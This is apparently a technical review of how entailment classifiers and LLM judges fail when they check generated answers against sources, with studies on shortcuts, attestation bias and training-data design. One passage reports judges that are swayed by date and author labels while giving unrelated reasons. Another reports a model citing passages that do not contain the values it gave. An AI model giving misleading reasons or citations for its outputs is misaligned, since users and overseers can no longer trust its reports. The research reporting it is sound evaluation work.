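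Each variant starts from a pair in SNLI's test set, such as "A yellow dog is running in a field near a mountain" and "A yellow dog is running outdoors." Masked language models, which predict missing words, supply replacements for a noun, verb or adjective that occurs in both sentences. A replacement must be the same part of speech, more probable in that position than the original word, and absent from the rest of the pair. It goes into both sentences. In one variant, "teenage" replaces "yellow." A teenage dog is an odd description, but the label is still entailment because a field is outdoors.

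The test uses 2,222 original pairs with 20 variants each. The researchers checked 100 variants by hand and found that 91 were good. They ran 13 classifiers, mostly versions of encoders such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, along with GPT-2 Large and OPT-1.3B, two small text generators adapted to the task.

When the variants were scored individually, no classifier's accuracy fell by more than about 1.4 points. When a pair counted as solved only if the classifier got at least 18 of its 20 variants right, scores were 4.3 to 8.6 points lower than on the original pairs. The drop reached about 20 points as the requirement rose towards all 20. Roughly one variant in eleven is flawed, so the strictest figure partly reflects bad variants, and the 18-out-of-20 figure is fairer.

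The mistakes also cluster on particular pairs. If a classifier were right 90% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 20 variants right for only 12% of pairs (0.9<sup>20</sup>). The classifiers did so for roughly 70%. When a classifier got the original pair right, it met the 18-out-of-20 standard 93% of the time, but it almost never did when it got the original wrong. Rewording a claim and scoring it again will therefore catch some unstable verdicts, but wrong verdicts usually will not change.

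Classifiers sometimes failed on an original pair but succeeded on a variant. When this happened with classifiers trained only on SNLI, the new word was about 2,000 times as common in the training data as the word it replaced. This suggests that gates may be unreliable when claims contain many uncommon terms, such as drug names or part numbers. Some other failures came from incorrect labels in the dataset. No classifier got any variant right for 31 of the original pairs, and only 29% of those pairs were labeled correctly.

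### Negation, numbers and time

MERGE swaps only nouns, verbs and adjectives, so a classifier can do well on it and still mishandle "not", "seven" or "before". Such words often determine whether a source supports a claim.

Classifiers can also learn a shortcut from negation. Of the 261 MultiNLI pairs that break the word-overlap shortcut, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". McCoy and colleagues note that a classifier could fit all 133 by learning that a negation found only in the premise means contradiction. If the museum's website reads "The café doesn't take cards, and children eat free," that rule would reject the correct claim "Children eat free." A negation found only in the hypothesis is also risky, because classifiers trained on SNLI learned to associate "not" in the hypothesis with contradiction. The claim "Children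 under 12 don't need a ticket" could score poorly against "Children under 12 enter free." Both mistakes lower the true-accept rate, which reduces coverage but does not let errors through.

SNLI's workers often replaced an exact count with "some" or "at least", which gives a classifier less practice at comparing exact figures. Other pairs require arithmetic. In one from MultiNLI, the premise describes a site sacked in AD 70 and flattened in AD 135, and the hypothesis is that 65 years passed between the two events.

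Human labels are not reliable here either. In another MultiNLI pair, the premise describes a 1994 opinion poll and the hypothesis changes the year to 1984, but three of five annotators labelled the pair as entailment. Zgreabăn and colleagues ran classifiers on variants of this pair. None matched the majority label, and on a strict reading the classifiers were right.

Changing a word for time or condition can change whether a sentence entails a claim. "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" entails that the actor slept, but not when "if" replaces "before". On HANS, BERT correctly rejected the clause after "if" only 49% of the time. It never rejected the main clause, so it labeled "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" as entailing that the lawyer danced. This error is dangerous in a gate because it lets through unsupported answers, such as one that promises everyone a refund when the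 policy promises it only if the museum closes early.

Newer tests provide less evidence about these words than about overlap. An operator whose documents depend on doses, deadlines or exceptions should write some test pairs about them.

### Sentence-trained classifiers on whole documents

SNLI's premises average 14 words, but a retrieved document can run to thousands. The paper introducing the SummaC fact-checker, cited by Goswami and Kurra, calls this a "mismatch in input granularity". Scoring each claim against separate passages and keeping the highest score avoids the problem only if one passage contains all the evidence.

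In *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System*, Yang and Huang (2026) illustrate the problem with the hypothesis that CityA, a made-up city, is the capital of CountryA.

| Premise | Entailment score |
|---|---|
| CityA is a capital city. | 0.03 |
| CityA is a city of CountryA. | 0.12 |
| Both sentences together | 0.63 |

Under the best-passage rule, the claim scores 0.12, so a gate will almost certainly withhold it. The operator also can't tell from the low score what went wrong. In a second example, the premise is "I am a dog". The hypothesis "I am a cat", which contradicts the premise, scores 0.023, and "You are a cat", which is unrelated to it, scores 0.022.

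Yang and Huang's remedy is to put related passages back together before the classifier scores them:

1. Cut the documents into chunks, and have a sentence encoder turn each chunk into a vector.
2. Link any two chunks whose vectors are no further apart than the average distance.
3. For every link, count how many of the shortest paths between chunks run along it. A link with a high count is a bridge between separate clusters of text.
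4. Starting with the busiest links, merge the chunks at either end, provided that the merged group stays within 1,024 tokens.
5. Score each group *k* against the answer, and average the scores with weights for relevance.

The final score is

*S* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *r*<sub>*k*</sub>*e*<sub>*k*</sub>

where *e*<sub>*k*</sub> is the classifier's entailment score for group *k*, and *r*<sub>*k*</sub> is the group's share of the total relevance as rated by another small model. The system accepts an answer if *S* is above 0.4. One of their test questions asks what position the manager of the Chinese football club Tianjin Quanjian once held, and the answer is "Captain". No single passage identifies Fabio Cannavaro as both the manager and a former captain, so the best score was 0.115. After the merge it was 0.842.

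They tested the method on HotPotQA-Derived, a set of questions that each need two documents. A language model wrote the wrong answers for the test, and these can differ from the errors a model makes on its own. In the hardest group, the wrong answers combine true facts incorrectly. HHEM-2.1-Open, a classifier with only 60 million parameters, scored 52.5% on that group alone, barely better than guessing, and about 82% with the full method. Five other classifiers gained between 6.7 and 23.6 points, but TrueTeacher, with 11 billion parameters, fell from 81.1% to 80.2%. Removing only the grouping step lowered the HHEM version's score by 19.6 points, so that step accounts for much of the gain. The whole system takes 85 milliseconds per answer, compared with 25 for HHEM alone.

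The method does not help on every kind of text. On the part of RAGTruth where generators describe structured tables, its F1 for catching bad responses was 41.0%, while flagging every response would give 78.3%. Yang and Huang explain that vector similarity poorly captures the link between a table's labels and its values. On HaluEval, the system was right only 58% of the time.

Accuracy on HotPotQA-Derived also doesn't separate wrong answers accepted from right answers rejected. Grouping puts more of the source's words into one premise, so a classifier that relies on word overlap could accept more wrong answers. Before relying on the method in a gate, an operator would want to know how it affects the false-accept rate.

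### Whether one robustness test predicts another

Researchers have built other test sets to expose classifiers' weaknesses, and Adversarial NLI is among the best known. People wrote hypotheses intended to fool a current classifier. The researchers then trained a stronger classifier and repeated the process, so each round targeted the remaining mistakes.

Boglioni and colleagues checked whether a good score on one such test is proof of robustness. They trained models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on SNLI or MultiNLI and tested them on seven other entailment datasets. The table shows accuracy for the largest model of each family after training on SNLI. Guessing would score 50% on every dataset.

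| Test set | OPT, 30 billion | OLMo2, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MultiNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail (science questions) | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| Adversarial NLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| PAWS (pairs with high word overlap) | 49.7 | 69.6 |

Someone who tested only on SciTail would choose OPT, and someone who tested only on PAWS would choose OLMo2.

Scores on different tests tend to rise together simply because a better-trained model does better at everything. Boglioni and colleagues removed this effect. At many points during training, they recorded each model's accuracy on the familiar dataset and on the unfamiliar ones. For each unfamiliar test *d*, they fitted a curve *f*<sub>*d*</sub> that predicts its accuracy from familiar accuracy, and calculated what was left over:

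*e*<sub>*d*</sub> = accuracy on *d* − *f*<sub>*d*</sub>(familiar accuracy)

Robustness does not appear to be a single quality, because the residuals for two tests did not consistently rise and fall together. The residuals for the same two tests could be positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another, and the correlation did not grow stronger with model size.

These correlations compare stages of one model's training, so they are most relevant to deciding which version of a classifier to keep. An operator who keeps the version with the best HANS score may be choosing one that is worse on negation or on science text. The table is more relevant to choosing between finished classifiers, and it also suggests that a vendor's score on one robustness test is weak evidence of how the classifier will do on others. The models are a few years old and were trained on few pairs,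 so their results may be more erratic than a production classifier's. Even so, an operator would need evidence before assuming that one test can stand in for the rest.

### Larger models and more varied data

Some evidence supports the common view that these are problems of small models trained on narrow data, and that scale has mostly dealt with them. The near-zero scores on HANS date from 2019. Among the OPT models trained on MultiNLI, HANS accuracy rose steadily with size, from 51.7% at 2.7 billion parameters to 59.3% at 30 billion. TrueTeacher handled evidence split between documents well enough that grouping the passages did not improve its performance.

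But size did not help on PAWS, where the same OPT models stayed below 50% at every size. Recent models still do worse when their training data comes from a different source than the test data. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) trained six language models on Hebrew entailment data and tested them on a Hebrew dataset called LCHAIM. Gemma-4-31B had an average F1 across labels of 0.67 after training on a general Hebrew set and 0.77 after training on LCHAIM's own data. For Gemma-4-12B, the scores were 0.63 and 0.70. The larger model scored higher in both cases, but the gap between its two scores was no smaller.

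The case for training on varied data is weaker. Five of the 13 classifiers in MERGE were trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, Adversarial NLI and a fact-checking dataset. They were among the most accurate overall, but under the 18-out-of-20 rule they lost 4.8 to 6.5 points, compared with 4.3 to 4.9 for the encoders trained on SNLI alone. In the Hebrew tests, Gemma-4-31B did worse on LCHAIM after training on five other datasets together (0.54) than after training on any one of them. More data helps when it contains cases a shortcut gets wrong, as with the HANS-style pairs that McCoy and colleagues added.

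A larger pretrained model still picks up shortcuts during further training. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to diagnose patients from short case descriptions. Some descriptions included an early suggestion from someone else, which was right 70% of the time in training. When the suggestion was misleading, accuracy dropped from 65.8% to 37.0%, although the medical evidence was identical. The model had learned to rely on the suggestion in the same way that SNLI classifiers learned to rely on the word "not", although its task wasn't entailment.

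Many gates use a small classifier instead of a large model because it costs much less to run, and the older failures are still relevant to these gates. One of the two classifiers in Goswami and Kurra's 2025 system is a version of RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI. BERT, trained on the same dataset, couldn't tell who had called whom. RoBERTa is stronger than BERT, but anyone who puts it in a gate should test it on HANS first.

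## How language models fail when they judge entailment

A general language model used as a judge may never have been trained on SNLI or MultiNLI pairs, so it has had less chance to learn the habits of the people who wrote them. But it has been trained on a large share of the web, and can often answer whether a claim is true without seeing the source. Attestation bias is the tendency to label a hypothesis as entailed, regardless of the premise, because the model would answer "true" if asked about the hypothesis alone.

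### The random-premise experiment

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, demonstrated the bias in three models: GPT-3.5, LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B. They used Levy/Holt, a dataset in which the premise and the hypothesis connect the same two things with different verb phrases. "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand", but not the reverse. The experiment had four steps:

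1. Ask the model whether the hypothesis alone is true, false or unknown.
2. Replace the premise's verb phrase with a random one, keeping the names. For the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas", the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas".
3. Show the model four worked examples, then ask whether the new premise entails the hypothesis.
4. Compare how often it answers "entailment" for hypotheses it believes and for all others.

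The random premises rarely support the hypotheses, so an "entailment" answer is usually a false accept. GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the hypotheses it judged true and 18.8% of the rest, a ratio of 2.2, compared with 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. A manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises happened to entail the hypothesis, so these rates somewhat overstate false accepts, but that alone is unlikely to explain a twofold difference.

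Telling the model to ignore whether the statements were true barely helped. With that instruction, GPT-3.5's rates were 39.0% and 17.6%, and their ratio stayed at 2.2.

The same reliance on memory makes a judge reject good claims about unfamiliar things. McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in both sentences, so that "India exports tons of rice" became "Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies". The correct verdicts stayed the same, but GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of true entailments with the original names, 66.5% with random rare names and 55.3% with random famous ones. An operator who measures a judge's true-accept rate on well-known facts should therefore expect a lower rate on a company's private documents.

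Word frequency has a similar effect. Specific words tend to be rarer than the general words they entail, as "sprint" is rarer than "run", so a model can often be right by accepting any hypothesis whose wording is more common than the premise's. With random premises and the names hidden, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a hypothesis when its wording was more common than the premise's. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that further training on entailment data strengthens this tendency.

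Ordinary test scores can hide attestation bias, because a model can often get the right label by judging only whether the hypothesis is true. McKenna and colleagues separated the pairs where this shortcut gives the right label from those where it gives the wrong one. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second.

### Using the bias to correct itself

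Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, tried to exploit the bias. Since anything a true premise entails is also true, a judge that merely checks whether the hypothesis is true will usually reach the right verdict when the premise is true. Their method therefore has the model swap the names in a pair for others that make the premise true. For example, "Lions are fed on hay" entails "Lions eat hay", but a model may reject the pair because lions don't eat hay. If horses replace lions, the model's belief that horses eat hay matches the correct verdict. The method typically creates about ten such pairs and averages the verdicts, since a single hypothesis could be true by coincidence.

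The table uses the same 0-to-100 scale.

| Model and method | Pairs where belief gives the right label | Pairs where it gives the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, asked directly | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, swapped names | 56.1 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, asked directly | 81.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, swapped names | 69.6 | 23.8 |

The gap between the two groups shrank from about 82 points to 46 for both models. GPT-3.5's gap shrank mostly because it did worse on the easy pairs, although its score on the whole test set rose from 23.9 to 35.5. The method is also of limited use in a gate. It multiplies the number of model calls, strengthens the frequency bias, and requires the source and the claim to mention the same two things, so it can't catch a wrong name such as Brad Pitt in the cast of *Titanic*.

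### Newer models

The bias is much weaker in some recent models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that, across 14 models, accuracy was on average 10.8 points lower on arguments whose logic conflicts with common sense than on arguments whose logic agrees with it. The gap was 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, but only 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.8 for GPT-OSS-20B.

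Written reasoning may partly explain this. *DERELAB* (2026), which tests whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence goes against it, found a significant bias towards the old conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. Qwen3-32B with extended thinking showed almost none on one of the two tasks. Reasoning is not always enough, however, since Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking still had a gap of 28 points on the syllogisms.

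*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to what a gate does. It replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones, then had 13 LLM judges grade answers against them. For the question of who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, the reference changed from "Shere Khan" to "Bing Russell". A judge that follows its instructions should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan". The table gives the percentage of answers the judges accepted when the replacement was a random name or term of the same type.

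| Judge | Trivia: answer matches reference | Trivia: answer conflicts with reference | Science: answer matches reference | Science: answer conflicts with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8 | 8.3 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 74.9 | 35.4 | 47.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 98.2 | 16.4 | 94.4 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5 | 98.7 | 7.4 | 98.8 | 8.2 |

GPT-4o mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the reference, which would reduce a gate's coverage. GPT-5 almost never did that, and its overall accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points. But its remaining errors were mostly false acceptances, the dangerous kind for a gate. It accepted 7 to 8% of true answers that matched its own knowledge but contradicted the reference. With the correct references, it accepted 2.9% of wrong answers on trivia and 4.8% on science. Random replacement references are often absurd, so a judge might reasonably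 treat them as mistakes. With plausible replacements, GPT-5 accepted 3.0% and 3.6% of the conflicting answers.

Belief does seem to cause the drop in accuracy, because the drop nearly vanished when the replacement was the answer the judge would have given. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its accuracy loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2.

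The wording of the task matters too. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to fact-check claims, first without evidence and then with it. When a model had consistently given the wrong verdict without evidence, accurate evidence corrected it in only 25 to 44% of cases. When DeepSeek-v3 had consistently been right, it kept its verdict 72% of the time despite doctored evidence. That is a strength in a fact-checker but would be an error in a gate that should check claims only against the source. The prompt for a gate should therefore ask whether the source supports the claim, rather than simply whether the claim is correct.

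### How a popular belief gets through a gate

Suppose an employee in the United States asks a company's chatbot how to resign. The staff handbook says only that resignations must be in writing, but the chatbot adds that the law requires two weeks' notice. Many people believe this, but it is generally false. The correct verdict is neutral, because the handbook doesn't mention notice. A judge that has learned the same misconception may still label the claim as entailed, and the employee will then see a false statement about the law that has supposedly been checked against the handbook.

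The effect on selective risk can be large. The earlier gate had a base error rate of 20% and a true-accept rate of 90%. With GPT-3.5's false-accept rates from the random-premise experiment, its selective risk is 10.3% if the judge would classify all the wrong answers as true without a premise, and 5.0% if it would classify none of them as true. With GPT-5's rates on the trivia questions, the corresponding figures are 2.0% and 0.8%. The gate is far safer with GPT-5, but wrong answers that the judge would classify as true without a premise still more than double the risk. Such errors may also be common, since the generator and the judge have usually been trained on much of the same text.

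Replacing the LLM judge with a trained classifier may not solve the problem. *Cited but Unused* (2026) edited the retrieved passages so that a generator answering from memory would contradict them. Qwen2.5-7B still gave 35 answers from memory with a citation attached, and none of the cited passages contained the value it gave. A DeBERTa classifier scored these claims higher on average (0.329) than claims that came from the passages (0.214), and it told the two groups apart no better than chance.

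### What the judge has to work with

A judge that can't see the source can rely only on what it learned in training and on how plausible the wording is. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The chatbot retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to answer. A judge that read only this reply flagged no error in three separate runs. When given the passages as well, it identified one that gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

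Researchers at the company Hosho tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, 100 from each of its 11 datasets. Each judge checked every claim once with its document in the prompt and once without it. Balanced accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 58.7% without the document and from 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The three judges scored within about two percentage points of each other in each condition, although Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini Flash.

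Putting the right document in the prompt also reduced the share of supported claims that the judge rejected, from 43% to 15%. Together with the balanced accuracies, this implies that the false-accept rate, the share of unsupported claims that the judge accepted, fell from a little over 40% to between 25% and 30%.

A gate can lose its source without anyone noticing if the search step fails, for instance, or the software cuts off a long document. A wrong document can be worse than none. When Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini Flash the source for a different question, it raised 20.9 false complaints per correct answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no source and 7.5 with the right one. Extra documents did less damage. Mixing the right source with up to ten irrelevant ones lowered the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points.

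Adding a correct reference answer can also backfire. The next table shows what happened when Gemini Flash checked sentences from news summaries.

| Text supplied with the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 56.5% |
| A human-written reference summary | 95% | 85% | 55.2% |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 76.9% |
| The article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% | 61.8% |

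Two good summaries of an article can select different facts. The judge apparently treated anything missing from the reference summary as unsupported, even when the article in the prompt supported it. On questions with a single correct answer, however, giving the judge a reference answer along with the source raised balanced accuracy by about 5 points. Operators should therefore leave reference summaries out of the prompt, but can include a reference answer when only one answer is correct.

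Kumar and colleagues also reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer by numbering the source's sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint. This lowered the share of errors the judge found by only half a percentage point.

### Labels that should not matter

Retrieved documents often come with dates, authors and other labels. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether such labels influence LLM judges. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose the better of two answers to a question, or the better of two stories, with 100 pairs of each kind. The researchers added a sentence about each text, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)", then swapped the labels and asked the models again.

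GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the second was labeled 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. Gemini's choices shifted by 16 points in the same test. GPT-4o also chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was attributed to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when those labels were swapped. The judges had to give a reason for every choice, but they never mentioned the labels and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

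The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to entailment. Choosing between two decent answers is partly a matter of taste, so a small influence can change the choice, whereas a source either supports a claim or doesn't. Some of the smaller shifts, of 3 to 7 points on 100 pairs, could also be noise. The missing explanations are more relevant to a gate, because they show that a judge's stated reasons don't reliably reveal what influenced it. Sometimes they do, as when Lee and colleagues read 50 of the cases in which step-by-step reasoning had led GPT-4o to a wrong verdict and found that in all 50 it openly overrode the reference with its own knowledge. An operator can test for hidden influences directly by changing the date or author on a set of sources and counting how many verdicts change.

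### A judge that agreed with people

LLMs can also judge entailment well. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) studied how chatbots respond to questions that assume something false, such as a request for evidence that the Great Sphinx is east of the Nile. The study used GPT-OSS 20B to judge whether each response agreed with the claim, disagreed with it or was neutral. The judge's prompt included worked examples and an instruction to disregard outside knowledge.

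Three people labelled 400 responses, and a majority agreed on 397 of them. The judge's F1 against these majority labels was 0.93 overall, 0.95 on agreement, 0.93 on disagreement and 0.80 on neutral responses. The three people agreed about 90% of the time, so the overall score had little room to improve.

This result is some evidence against a strong attestation bias. When users neutrally asked GPT-OSS about false claims, it gave an accurate response 79% of the time. When they demanded a report confirming the claim, the rate fell to 30%. Many of those reports therefore supported claims the same model would reject if asked neutrally, yet the judge's F1 on responses to such demands was 0.94. The judge seems to have assessed what the text said, even when it was false.

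The judge may score differently in a gate. About half of the sample was the judge model's own output, and a model may judge its own errors leniently. The responses were also written about the claim, so most of them clearly supported or rejected it. A gate will receive more neutral cases, because a retrieved document often contains nothing about the claim.

That makes the lowest of the three scores the most important one for a gate. A gate withholds both neutral and contradicted outputs, so the harmful mistake is labelling a neutral response as agreement. The F1 of 0.80 doesn't show how often the judge made this mistake, but it could have done so on up to a third of the neutral responses. Suppose a generator produces 200 wrong answers, of which 160 add something that isn't in the source and 40 contradict it. A judge that accepts only 20% of the first group and 5% of the second will still release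 34 wrong answers, 32 of them from the first group.

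## Specifying the data a judge is trained on

Operators who train their own judge can reduce many of the failures described so far by controlling how the training pairs are made and setting requirements for the finished dataset.

### Pairs from people and from rules

The crowd-written pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI cover many everyday inferences but also reflect the workers' writing habits. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) attributes one habit, using negation to write contradictions, to ease, since the quickest way to contradict "A boy in a large pool" is to write "Nobody is in a pool".

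Producing training examples with rules costs less than paying people to do it. A program takes a true sentence and swaps a name or number, or inserts a "not". It could turn the museum's "Children under 12 enter free" into "Children under 21 enter free", and labelling the new sentence as an error would almost always be right. A judge trained on such pairs gets practice at spotting local substitutions, but none at spotting invented details, such as a café, or true facts that a generator has combined wrongly. Subtler errors are also common. Sinha classed 87% of the errors in HaluEval as rewordings or inferences that seem to follow from the source.

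### MiniCheck's procedure

*MiniCheck* uses GPT-4 to write harder cases. Its first method starts with a human-written claim, such as "Maya gets in free and can buy lunch at the museum," and builds documents around it.

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts: Maya gets in free, and she can buy lunch.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. For the first fact, they might be "Children under 12 enter free" and "Maya is nine."
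3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences in its own words without drawing the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence missing, such as Maya's age. It then checks that the fact no longer follows from the other sentence in the pair and the claim's remaining facts. If so, the new document becomes an example that doesn't support the claim.
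5. The procedure also makes smaller claims from subsets of the facts. The document without Maya's age still supports "Maya can buy lunch at the museum."

The second method starts from documents that people wrote, so that the premises look more like real ones. It cuts each document into three chunks and has GPT-4 summarise each chunk in one sentence. It then deletes the chunk's sentences one at a time and checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. It also checks each summary against the other two chunks, which may contain the same facts in different words.

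The two methods produced 14,000 pairs. The developers added 21,000 pairs from Adversarial NLI and trained a language model called Flan-T5 on the mixture. It averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 61.4% for the same model trained instead on all 163,000 Adversarial NLI pairs. AlignScore provides a cleaner comparison. It had already been trained on 4.7 million examples, and further training on 14,000 synthetic ones raised its score from 70.4% to 72.7%. Examples that fit the task seem to matter more than quantity. However, GPT-4 checked many of the labels, so a judge trained on them may learn GPT-4's mistakes.

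The same claim appears with documents that support it and documents that don't, so a classifier can't learn much from the claim alone. But its length is still a cue, because longer claims are more likely to be unsupported. If a document lacks Maya's age, the full claim is always unsupported, but only one of the two single-fact claims is. A judge could therefore learn to reject claims for being long.

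### Cues in text written by models

Models asked for hypotheses without such pairing can produce stronger cues to the label than crowdworkers do. In October 2024, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* gave three models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received and a third of SNLI's training premises. It then trained BERT classifiers to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. The table gives their accuracy in percent; guessing would score about 33%.

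| Hypotheses used for training | Tested on people's | Tested on Llama 2's | Tested on Mistral's | Tested on GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's (SNLI) | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2's | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral's | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4's | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

The cues weakened from one writer to another but never disappeared. The classifier trained on people's hypotheses did better on GPT-4's than on people's, which suggests that GPT-4 used the same patterns more consistently. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, more than a fifth of them. Some of the other giveaway words came directly from the examples in the prompt.

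The researchers agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels overall, but with only 84% of its entailment labels and 73% of Llama 2's. Wrong entailment labels are the worst kind of labeling error for a gate because they train the judge to accept unsupported claims.

These models are old, and other procedures have done better. In *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), classifiers that saw only the claim scored closer to chance when trained on generated scientific claims than when trained on claims from the existing SciFact dataset. Variety also seems to help. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) reports that GNLI, a dataset with model-written premises and hypotheses from many domains, significantly improved performance on unfamiliar domains.

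### Requesting specific types of error

In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) had language models make specific kinds of mistake. A model first writes an accurate summary of a document and links each sentence to its evidence. Given an error type, it then plans a change, explains it and rewrites one sentence. Nine strategies give nine faulty versions of each summary, and the original stays in the data as a correct example. The training set has 15,660 examples, each with the evidence, an explanation and a correction.

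The researchers trained two small models, both called InFi-Checker, on this data and compared them with six general models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives the percentage of errors whose type each model identified correctly.

| Error type | How the model creates it | General models | InFi-Checker (Llama version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | changes a relation, or turns a forecast into a fact | 64–86 | 95 |
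| Entity | swaps names, or shortens a precise term until its meaning changes | 57–76 | 90 |
| Circumstance | swaps details such as time or place | 34–62 | 79 |
| Coreference | swaps pronouns, or credits one subject with another's actions | 9–75 | 95 |
| Discourse link | reverses the order of events, or cause and effect | 0–27 | 87 |
| Outside information | adds a detail that the source lacks | 47–95 | 100 |

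General models did worst on discourse links, though the percentages imply only about 30 test examples of that type. A general model may also have detected an error but mislabelled its type, which wouldn't matter for a gate. A more serious problem for a gate is that GPT-5 classified only 41% of the correct summaries as error-free.

InFi-Checker had an advantage because its test was built by the same procedure as its training data. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the test errors instead, the two versions' balanced accuracy fell from 91% and 92% to 81% and 82%. On FRANK, where people labelled errors that summarisers had actually made, the better version scored 77.2% and DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted with one example, scored 77.1%. InFi-Checker's lead probably shrank partly because FRANK's scoring didn't require the right error type. The training still helped on six more benchmarks, where it raised Qwen3-8B's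 average F1 from 72.5% to 83.7%, above MiniCheck's 81.4% and below GPT-5's 85.9%.

### Errors that nobody requested

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, call an error natural if a generator makes it while doing its ordinary task. Natural errors are the closest to those a gate will have to detect, but they can be messier than constructed ones. *OptArgus* (2026), which checks optimisation models written by language models, notes that one natural output may contain several interacting errors.

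Training a judge on natural errors doesn't guarantee that it will work on other datasets. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) tested detectors that mark which words in a text are wrong. One was trained on RAGTruth, whose labelled errors come from real model outputs. Its F1 was 0.84 on RAGTruth's own summaries but 0.32 and 0.36 on two other sets of summaries. GPT-5-mini, prompted to reason first, scored 0.54, 0.39 and 0.51 on the same three sets.

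The detectors also tended to reproduce the error rate of their training data. Errors are rare in RAGTruth's summaries, and the detector trained on them marked too few errors elsewhere. Errors appeared in 96% of the training examples for another detector, PsiloQA, which marked so many words that it scored 0.05 on RAGTruth's summaries. Huang and Lane recommend keeping the error rate expected in use, or modelling it explicitly, rather than simply balancing the classes. They also recommend making sure that rare error types appear. A new threshold can correct some of the bias, but it can't make up for error types missing from the training data.

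### Fine-tuning on scientific claims

A 2025 competition shows how much a few thousand labelled examples from the target task can help. *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,592 claims from a commercial research assistant's answers, each with up to 20 abstracts as its source. A language model was used to corrupt 65% of the claims. Teams labelled each claim as entailment, contradiction or unverifiable, which corresponds to neutral.

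In *From RAG to Reality*, Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025) took a DeBERTa classifier already trained on more than 800,000 entailment pairs and fine-tuned it on the competition's claims. It ranked fourth on the public leaderboard with a weighted F1 of 0.58. Qwen3-8B, prompted with two examples per label, scored 0.45. That comparison overstates the advantage of fine-tuning, because Qwen was given only two references per claim and had its reasoning mode switched off. Another team scored 0.56 by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash.

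The best entry in the final test, a combination of fine-tuned classifiers, still had a weighted F1 of only 0.62. Disputed labels explain part of this low score. Every test claim was one on which an expert and a language model had disagreed. When two experts independently labelled claims of this kind, they agreed on 55% of them (a kappa of 0.30). Scoring one expert's labels against the other's gives a weighted F1 of about 0.54, lower than the winning system's. The comparison is not exact, because the systems were scored against labels that a third expert had settled, but a stronger model trained on the same labels might not score much higher.

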